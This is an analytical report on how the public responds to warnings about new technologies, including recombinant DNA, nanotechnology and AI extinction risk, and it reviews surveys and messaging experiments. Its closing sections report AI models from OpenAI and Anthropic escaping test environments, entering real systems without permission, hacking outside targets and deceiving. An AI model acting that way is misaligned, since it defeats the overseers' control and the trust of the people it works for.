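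The main analysis included only parents who had opened both versions of the future, and more of them remained in the report group (659) than in the letter groups (515 and 480). If letter readers dropped out because they cared less about climate, their absence should have made the letters look more effective, so this probably doesn't explain the null result. A more serious limit is that the letters hardly changed how distant climate change felt on the two dimensions measured, so the experiment shows that it is hard to reduce psychological distance with a letter but leaves open whether reducing it would make a difference. Writing letters may also work better than reading them. A study in 63 countries, which Powdthavee and colleagues cite, found that having people write letters to future generations was among the most successful ways to increase support for climate policy.

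### Is there only so much worry?

People may also worry little about a serious danger because they are already worried about something else. According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, when worry about one danger rises, worry about others falls. Weber describes a test with Argentine farmers, who rated their worry about politics, weather, costs and crop prices from 0 to 10 while planning a season. They then planned it again with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the weather rose, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the weather, with a correlation of about −0.5.

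The farmers may have been ranking their worries. Someone who rates four problems side by side and then learns that one has become worse may lower the score for another to show which matters most, even if that other problem worries them as much as before. Weber's other example, that Americans seemed to worry less about the environment after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, comes from observation rather than a controlled test.

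Other evidence goes against the hypothesis that people have a fixed amount of worry. Kasperson reports that between 1987 and 1989, Americans became much more concerned about all kinds of environmental problems at once. The Covid-19 pandemic was a far harder test of the hypothesis than a weather forecast, because it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry. Concern about climate change should have dropped sharply if the hypothesis were right, but researchers who looked for such a drop found little or none.

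Attention may be more limited than worry. Newspapers have limited space, and AIP describes how editors tire of any subject that produces no striking new events. Activists also have limited time, however much they worry. In the early 1980s many left environmental causes to campaign against nuclear weapons, and towards the end of the decade, as the Cold War eased, reformers could turn back to the environment. This matters for the charge that talk of extinction crowds out worry about AI's present harms, because a subject can lose news coverage without people becoming less worried about it. Similarly, AI's low rank among voters' concerns doesn't show that other worries have left people less able to worry about AI.

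## Recombinant DNA and nanotechnology

The first warnings about recombinant DNA and nanotechnology, like the warning about spray cans, came before anyone had seen any harm. In 1974 molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop some of their own recombinant DNA experiments, and two years later Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended part of the research. In 2000 the computer engineer Bill Joy warned that microscopic machines might destroy all life, but years later most Americans had still heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

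### The biologists' pause

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. By 1973 researchers could put it into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and a committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg did so. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published the committee's conclusions in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal Science.

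Researchers grew the new DNA in *E. coli*. Some strains of this bacterium live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The letter warned that a gene inserted in a laboratory might therefore spread among people, animals or plants. The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would hold back some worthwhile research.

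Two of the eleven signatories to the call for a moratorium, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped develop the technique, so they were holding back their own field. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science. Their restraint made the warning harder to dismiss as salesmanship than one from an executive who keeps building the product.

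About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The safest experiments required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while the riskiest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which the participants expected to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

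### The hearings in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June and warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. Residents picketed city hall. After a second hearing on 7 July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

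The council acted even though nobody could name anyone recombinant DNA had harmed, partly because the scientists themselves had been cautious. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the researchers' willingness to pause as an admission of guilt. Scientists also disagreed in public, with Nobel laureates on both sides. Saundra Graham, a councillor, inferred that they must be deeply divided if they needed politicians to settle the matter. When councillors asked whether there was zero risk, scientists answered with probabilities, which did little to calm the audience.

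People also had recent reasons to distrust official assurances, including Watergate, the Vietnam War and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left black men with syphilis untreated. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appealed to this distrust at the hearing. He said that an expert on a safety committee who saw no danger at all was "the last person that I am willing to trust" (GBH News, *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026).

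Residents also knew which building the bacteria might escape from, and their city council could refuse to allow the laboratory. Someone worried about extinction from AI has no comparable council meeting to attend, and no city council could prevent extinction by turning down one laboratory.

It is hard to tell how many residents were frightened. Vellucci loathed Harvard, and the historian Luis Campos told GBH News that the mayor saw the hearing as a chance to stand up for working-class residents against the universities. The crowded chamber and one-vote majority show that a determined group cared, but they don't measure opinion across the city.

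### How the rules calmed the dispute

The council also set up a review board, which the city manager filled with people who had never done biological research, rather than with supporters and opponents of the work. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a doctor. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. They recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with a few extra safeguards. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, the council passed the resulting ordinance unanimously in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted for it.

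David Clem, then a councillor, told GBH News that the board had taken the issue away from grandstanding politicians and "neutralized it by slowing things down". Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate who co-founded the drug company Biogen, said the clear rules had also removed much of the uncertainty about working in the city. Sharp and Clem, who later made money developing property for biotechnology companies, both had reasons to remember the process fondly. But King, who had wanted stricter rules, also considers them a step forward.

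Only seven months passed between the moratorium in Cambridge and the unanimous vote, too little time for a long safety record to have settled the dispute. The board and its rules probably did more to end it. The safety record helped keep it settled afterwards. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to the research in the following 50 years, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. That record does not show that the rules prevented a disaster. Neer points out that organisms had always exchanged genes in nature, so the experiments may never have been as dangerous as the committee feared.

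In a television interview in March 1977, Berg said that the warning had been right at the time but that he was not sure he would do it again, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science.

Many people still believed genetic engineering could be dangerous after the political debate had calmed. In the autumn of 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, commissioned a survey of 1,273 American adults. Its report *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987) found that only 19% had heard of any potential dangers from genetically engineered products, but 52% thought such products at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger to people or the environment. Just 12% could describe a specific danger they had heard or read about, according to the chapter *Environmental Applications of Biotechnology*. Many people therefore seem to have formed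 their opinion only when the interviewer asked, as they may do with extinction from AI.

The survey also found that people could expect serious harm without wanting to stop the research. Another chapter, *The Future of Biotechnology*, reports that 82% wanted research into genetic engineering to continue, as did 77% of those who thought danger likely. It also reports that 77% supported strict regulation because the potential danger was so great, while 55% agreed that the risks had been greatly exaggerated, so at least 32% must have agreed with both statements. Some of them were probably agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out, though a person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and still needs strict rules. Nobody had asked the same questions in 1976, so the survey can't show how far concern had fallen.

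People also disliked not knowing the size of a risk. When the chance of losing some local species was 1 in 1,000, 55% approved of a modified organism that would greatly increase farm production. Only 46% approved when the chance was "unknown, but very remote". This preference is reasonable if people doubt that anyone can know that an unknown risk is remote. The result suggests that measuring a risk and publishing the figure can reassure people even when the figure isn't especially low.

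Like the AI warnings of 2023, the biologists' warning came from leading researchers, and other experts disputed it when there were no known victims. It is closest to the March 2023 letter, which also asked for a pause in a defined kind of work. But the biologists feared outbreaks of disease rather than human extinction. They could also name the experiments to avoid, test whether their bacteria survived outside the laboratory and weaken them if they did. AI researchers have not generally agreed on an equivalent precaution. A trusted board might calm people about AI too, whether or not it made AI safer.

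### Modified food in Europe

Reassurance failed when genetically modified food reached European shops in the late 1990s. Many experts considered it as safe as ordinary food, and Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, note that scientists have usually seen less risk in food biotechnology than the public has. But British ministers had also promised that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them offered his small daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE, a disease of cattle, had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Modified soya arrived from America that autumn, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya. Shoppers had not chosen it and saw little benefit from it, and once they had an alternative they could refuse it with almost no expense or trouble. Supermarkets could win customers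 by removing it. By 1999 British chains were doing so, and European governments had largely stopped approving new modified crops. The beef scandal had produced victims, though not of modified food, and had discredited the people whose job was to reassure the public. All these factors came together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Shoppers can't protect themselves from extinction by AI by refusing to buy a product.

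### Machines that copy themselves

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of molecules. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of the magazine Wired. Joy was not a nanotechnologist, and his essay also covered genetic engineering and intelligent robots. He argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, but that small groups might be able to misuse these newer technologies with knowledge alone. What they made might also copy itself. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work.

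The most extreme scenario in the essay, called "grey goo", came from *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler. In this scenario, a tiny machine builds copies of itself from whatever is around it, the copies do the same, and together they consume the biosphere.

The scenario depends on repeated doubling. Suppose one machine weighs a trillionth of a gram and the number doubles every 20 minutes. After 100 doublings, or about 33 hours, about 10³⁰ machines would together weigh about a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. Yet 200 minutes earlier they would have weighed only a thousandth as much, so anyone who waited for widespread damage before acting would have very little time left. Real machines would multiply more slowly as they ran short of energy and materials, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who worked on nanoscale carbon,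 argued that nobody could build them.

Joy's warning is closer in content to the AI warnings than the biologists' letter is. Joy warned that a technology people expected to be useful might kill everyone, and no accident had yet occurred. However, the nanotechnology products in shops, such as sunscreen with tiny particles, gave no hint of the danger because they couldn't copy themselves, whereas AI systems already do some of the intellectual work that the warnings are about. Joy also wrote alone, while hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement.

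### Few people had heard of nanotechnology

Americans had little chance to worry about nanotechnology because most knew almost nothing about it. In an August 2006 Peter D. Hart poll of 1,014 adults, 10% had heard a lot about it and 20% had heard some, according to the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*. EPA's *Public Involvement Network News* reports that a year later the share who had heard a lot had fallen to 6%, and about 70% had heard little or nothing, although companies had sold an estimated $50 billion worth of nanotechnology goods worldwide in 2006. In the 2009 poll, 30% had heard a lot or some, the same as in 2006, according to ScienceBlog's *Nanotechnology and synthetic biology*.

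Few people feared Joy's scenario, even when asked about it directly. In a 2007 survey, Scheufele and colleagues asked about seven possible harms from nanotechnology, including self-replicating robots. About one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers considered the robots a risk, according to NNI's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), a summary from the US government's nanotechnology programme. Self-replicating robots were the lowest-rated harm of the seven.

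*The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* (Simons, Zimmer and colleagues, 2009) found that Germans' favourable attitude to nanotechnology rested on hope and fascination instead of knowledge, and that they saw little risk because they had no vivid, frightening images of possible hazards. Grey goo is such an image, so evidently it is not enough for one to exist. People also have to come across it and connect it with the technology they are asked about instead of with science fiction.

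Lack of awareness is a much weaker explanation for the public's calm about AI. Most Americans have used AI, and many tell pollsters that extinction is likely. In this respect AI is more like the atomic bomb in 1946, which was famous but left many people unworried.

### Who worried more, scientists or the public?

Two studies published in 2007 seem to conflict on whether experts or lay people saw more danger in nanotechnology. Scheufele and colleagues found American scientists more worried than the public about some of its effects. *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, by Siegrist, Keller and colleagues, found that lay people in Switzerland saw more risk than experts did.

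| | Scheufele and colleagues | Siegrist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,015 American adults, by telephone | 375 Swiss lay people |
| Experts | 363 American nanotechnology researchers, by post | 46 experts |
| Task | Say whether nanotechnology may lead to each of seven benefits and seven harms | Rate the risks and benefits of 20 applications, described in short scenarios |
| Who saw more risk | The public for five harms, scientists for two | The public, for every category of application |

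The results conflict less than they seem to. American scientists were also less worried than the public about most of the harms, including lost privacy, lost jobs and an arms race. They were more worried only about pollution and new health problems. Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007) reported that more than 30% of the scientists were concerned about health, compared with 20% of the public. If Scheufele and colleagues had asked only for a rating of the technology's overall risk, that difference could easily have disappeared.

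The two research teams also asked about different things. An American who had never heard of nanotechnology had little reason to agree that it might cause pollution, but a scientist who knew that nobody had done the necessary research had good reason to agree, even without expecting any pollution. Dietram Scheufele explained that the scientists were saying "we don't know", not reporting problems. In the Swiss study, however, the researchers had to tell lay people about possible risks and benefits before asking for ratings, as *Low Risks, High Public Concern* (Scholz and Siegrist, 2008) explains. Hearing about the risks may have created some of the concern that the study measured.

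The choice of experts may matter too. Scheufele and colleagues drew theirs from about 1,000 frequently cited American researchers, while Siegrist and colleagues used a small group who were easy to reach. The countries also differ, and Scheufele and colleagues mention American optimism about technology as one reason for the public's favourable view. With so many differences, comparing the two studies can't show which one mattered most.

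Scheufele and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap in the United States. Scientists and officials had been discussing the lack of safety research, and campaigners had been lobbying regulators, but the news media paid little attention. After one environmental group asked the government to regulate products containing tiny silver particles, Amazon and another retailer deleted the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of these products, and the public hardly noticed. This attenuation by omission has no close parallel in AI, where companies advertise the technology by name and newspapers have reported the warnings prominently.

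In the Swiss study, dread and trust in government agencies helped to explain which applications people found risky. Lay people still rated asbestos, mobile phones and genetically modified tomatoes as riskier than all 20 uses of nanotechnology, according to Nanowerk's *Trust will be a key factor in the public's acceptance of nanotechnology* (2007). They also trusted the agencies less than experts did. Siegrist and colleagues concluded that the public would be less concerned if the authorities earned more trust. That is plausible, although the study did not test it by changing anyone's trust. But in a related survey of companies that made or used nanomaterials, 65% said they did no risk assessments where tiny particles were involved. If agencies had won the public's trust without changing that, people would have worried less even though the products were no better tested.

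## Experiments on which AI warnings move people

The cases of spray cans, recombinant DNA and nanotechnology differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which features of each warning alarmed people or left them calm. Experiments can separate these features by giving similar groups different messages. Researchers have tested AI warnings this way, but they have mostly measured what people say immediately afterwards, which may show belief or worry but not alarm.

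### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement argued that it distracted people from harms AI was already causing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Two experiments included only Americans (3,000 and 4,800 people), and the third included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

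Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction to the story. One group read about catastrophe from AI, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not changing. There was also a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale in the June experiment, but after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, it could be due to chance. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of 69 tests would look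 significant by chance alone.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In February, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too (by 0.18 points). The best evidence for distraction comes from the May experiment, where such readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger June experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If the headlines distract people at all, the effect is probably small. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes concludes only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The experiments did not test the critics' other worry,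 that such discussion diverts lawmakers or research money.

Participants in June thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, much as Germans had rated the end of humanity no worse than loneliness. However, a ten-point scale leaves little room to rate extinction as worse than a serious social problem.

### Frightening and hopeful articles

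Whether a frightening text works better than a hopeful one depends on what the writer wants from readers. Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, or none. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it as extremely low was a third of the control group's. It also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one seemed to raise it most, though the difference could be due to chance. Its readers found it more credible and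 were more confident that regulation would work.

Each tone had only one article, so some other feature of the texts could explain these differences. Johanna also acknowledges testing too many things without solid hypotheses.

A warning can also make people think worse of AI in general without clearly convincing them of the danger it describes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterward, they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, was about 147,000 for the first result and 37 for the second.

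It was unclear whether the readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI. The questions about control differed before and after the reading, which adds noise, but so did the questions about safety testing. The affect heuristic could explain the pattern, since people who feel worse about AI may judge it more harshly on matters the text barely covered. However, this part of the study had no comparison group, and 97 people are too few to rule out a modest change in views on control.

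The other 718 participants read neutral descriptions of AI, some of which used humanlike terms such as "think". The humanlike terms made little or no difference to participants' views. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its wording, at least after a single reading.

### Ranking 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

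Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Each of the 18 messages appeared about three times per person and about 3,500 times in the whole survey. A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often would score zero.

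Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did very well, with little difference between them, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, accounted for much of the poor score for mental health.

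The ranking doesn't show that extinction messages fail to persuade people. If every respondent found a jobs message slightly more compelling than an extinction message, the jobs message would win every direct comparison, even if both would persuade almost the same number of people to sign a petition. The ranking also reflects only what respondents said would move them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

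Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. They hope that anger about present harms will lead to independent audits and safety testing before release, which could also reduce the risk of extinction, but they concede that such a campaign might achieve no more than parental controls on chatbots. They believe in the extinction risk themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. However, they wrote the messages, and they ran the test to validate a case they had already built from other evidence.

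### Death, exponential growth and personal reference

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction warnings. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious. People then defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and playing down or rejecting the reminder. On this account, a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets people's attention, but most then dismiss the warning.

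Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every six months. After five years it will have doubled ten times and reached 1,024 times its starting level. Someone who expects every six months to add as much as the first six did will predict only 11 times the starting level. A scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster may therefore sound absurd to them.

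The remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better and engage with it more when they can connect it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and although films give people something to compare it with, they may also make it seem like fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these explanations in the case of AI. They did not design their message test to distinguish between the explanations, but some of its results are relevant.

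The idea that people avoid thinking about death does not explain the ranking well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet messages about them scored higher than messages about inequality, which is not an especially deadly subject. Johanna's experiment also fits this explanation poorly, because the frightening article made readers less likely to rate the risk as extremely low. Readers found that article less credible, which might reflect some defensiveness, but they could also have thought it was one-sided.

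The test did not measure how well respondents understood exponential growth, so it is not evidence for or against that explanation. Underestimating exponential growth might make people think that dangerous AI is far off or impossible, but it cannot explain why most voters who already expect extinction still put other issues first.

Personal reference fits the success of the jobs and children themes better, but not perfectly. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to both themes, although many of them must have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. These respondents may have been thinking of their families or of other people's children. But extinction would kill those people too, so concern for others doesn't explain why the extinction messages did worse. Perhaps people find it easier to picture a relative losing a job than to picture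 extinction.

Another difficulty is that most studies of the 1983 film *The Day After* found no effect on viewers' opinions about nuclear policy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the film could mobilise people because the destruction of Hiroshima and the Second World War had given them a reference point, but that was evidently not enough to change those opinions.

### An hour at Harvard

People who come to hear the argument in full can change their minds about the size of the risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on that book, which he co-wrote. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physics teacher Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of the 89 who completed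 a survey both before and after the event.

The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

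| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 12-point rise among the 15 newcomers is equivalent to nine of them each moving up by one 20-point range. All the groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain the newcomers' larger rise. People who already knew the argument may have had less to learn from hearing it again. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people.

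The audience was far from typical. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Results from this audience can show that some people become more worried, instead of recoiling, when they listen to an hour of argument about human extinction, but not how many members of the public would do the same. They also can't fairly test terror management theory, because people who avoid thoughts of death would probably stay away from such a talk. The event had no control group or follow-up, and some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to.

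Asking people directly whether a message changed them can make it seem more powerful. In a pilot experiment in *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay in favour of AI outreach campaigns, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, though only 21% said they were much more concerned. At Harvard, people instead gave an estimate before and after, and a third raised it after about an hour. Different materials and audiences may explain part of the gap, but "more concerned" is also an easy, polite answer to give someone who has just tried to raise concern.

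### Making a distant danger feel close

The letters from 2050 left open whether reducing psychological distance makes a difference. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduced that distance for two other dangers, cuts to American science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, but they did not test warnings about AI.

Participants told an AI system about their lives, and it then wrote the opening of a story in which the danger affected them personally. In the science story, cuts to training grants meant a 14-month wait to see a specialist doctor. In the satellite story, an attack disrupted everyday life. Participants continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases. Comparison groups either read a ready-made story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The science experiment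 had 1,007 participants and the satellite experiment had 894.

The table shows how much higher people who wrote the personal story scored than each comparison group. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| What changed | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the danger felt | Read a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
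| How close the danger felt | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Read a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Wrote about something unrelated | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.54 means the average person who wrote a personal story supported the policy more strongly than about 71% of those who read a ready-made one. With a gap of 0.16, the figure is about 56%.

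Both dangers came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people had more settled opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. They did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and they used different questions to measure support in each experiment. Still, the results show that making a danger feel closer does not reliably change what people want done about it.

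People's answers about AI extinction vary so much with the wording of the question that their opinions are probably unsettled, which would make a personal story more likely to move them. But it is hard to write a story about everyday life after human extinction. One participant found even the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some participants also became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. All participants answered right after writing, so the effects may not have lasted.

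### Data centres on the ballot

Outside experiments, many Americans have acted against AI by opposing data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, roughly as much as in the whole of 2025. Politicians in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the same three months.

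On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. The measures they approved included five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

These contests probably took place where opposition was already strong, so they can't show what the whole country thinks. But in at least one state, opposition is more widespread. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio also had 21 of the 41 contests, and the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after making data centres central to his campaign.

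These voters were alarmed, but little of their alarm seems to be about extinction. They said they worried about water, electricity, noise and how much land the sites take up, and they might object to any large industrial site that brought the same problems. Some may also have voted to express a wider dislike of AI, but the results alone don't show whether they did.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

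News reports of suicides linked to chatbots have drawn far more public interest than warnings of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, after reports in April 2023 about a Belgian man, in October 2024 about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, and in August 2025 about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the international AI safety summit in November 2023, but rose in late August 2025.

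Google's figures show only relative interest, not how many people searched. But participants in the team's focus groups repeatedly mentioned Setzer and Raine as examples of the worst that could happen. In the team's June 2025 survey of five countries, before the news about Raine, 69% of parents were already worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

Searches for "AI extinction" also rose slightly in August 2025, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to the interest in the suicides. If they are right, news of a present harm briefly drew some attention to extinction rather than away from it.

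### Nearness, victims and remedies

The suicides may attract interest largely because they have identifiable victims, just as one named child attracts more donations than statistics about millions. But people can also act without such a victim, as opponents of data centres did.

Nearness explains the data centre votes well, because residents would live beside the buildings. It explains public interest in the suicides only in a looser sense. Most people who searched for news of them lived far from Belgium, Florida and California, but a parent anywhere can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot. The satellite and science experiments suggest that a feeling of closeness does not always change people's views on policy.

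The availability of a remedy could explain both cases. A town can refuse permission for a building, and parents can limit a child's use of chatbots or demand that companies protect children. Johanna's experiment offers some support for this explanation, since people who believed that regulation would work were more likely to favour it. Extinction has no local remedy. But data centres also have drawbacks that residents can be fairly sure of, so being easy to refuse can't be the whole explanation.

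Another possibility is that people respond when they know something has already gone wrong. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests this. It reports how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk in focus groups held in July and August 2026. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as grounds for fearing catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

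In August the script instead described an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified and no longer found catastrophe implausible. The incident showed a failure of control, the signal that AI had lacked in 2023, although it had not happened near the participants and had no identifiable victim like Setzer or Raine.

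Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not account for the whole effect. The summary gives no scores or number of participants, and focus groups are too small to represent the public. In the July round, participants supported all six proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe. People can therefore favour rules that might prevent extinction without being alarmed about it.

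## The warnings of September 2026

The escape that horrified Engagious's August focus groups was one of at least two that summer. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. In September, current and former employees of these companies warned that AI might kill everyone, and far more people noticed than in 2023. Polls taken afterward found a lot of concern, but most asked new questions, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings changed public opinion.

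### Three weeks of warnings and denials

In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. It asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause work on the most advanced systems. SmarterArticles reports that the bill's penalties were modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work.

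Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That night Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of this happening within the next decade is more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

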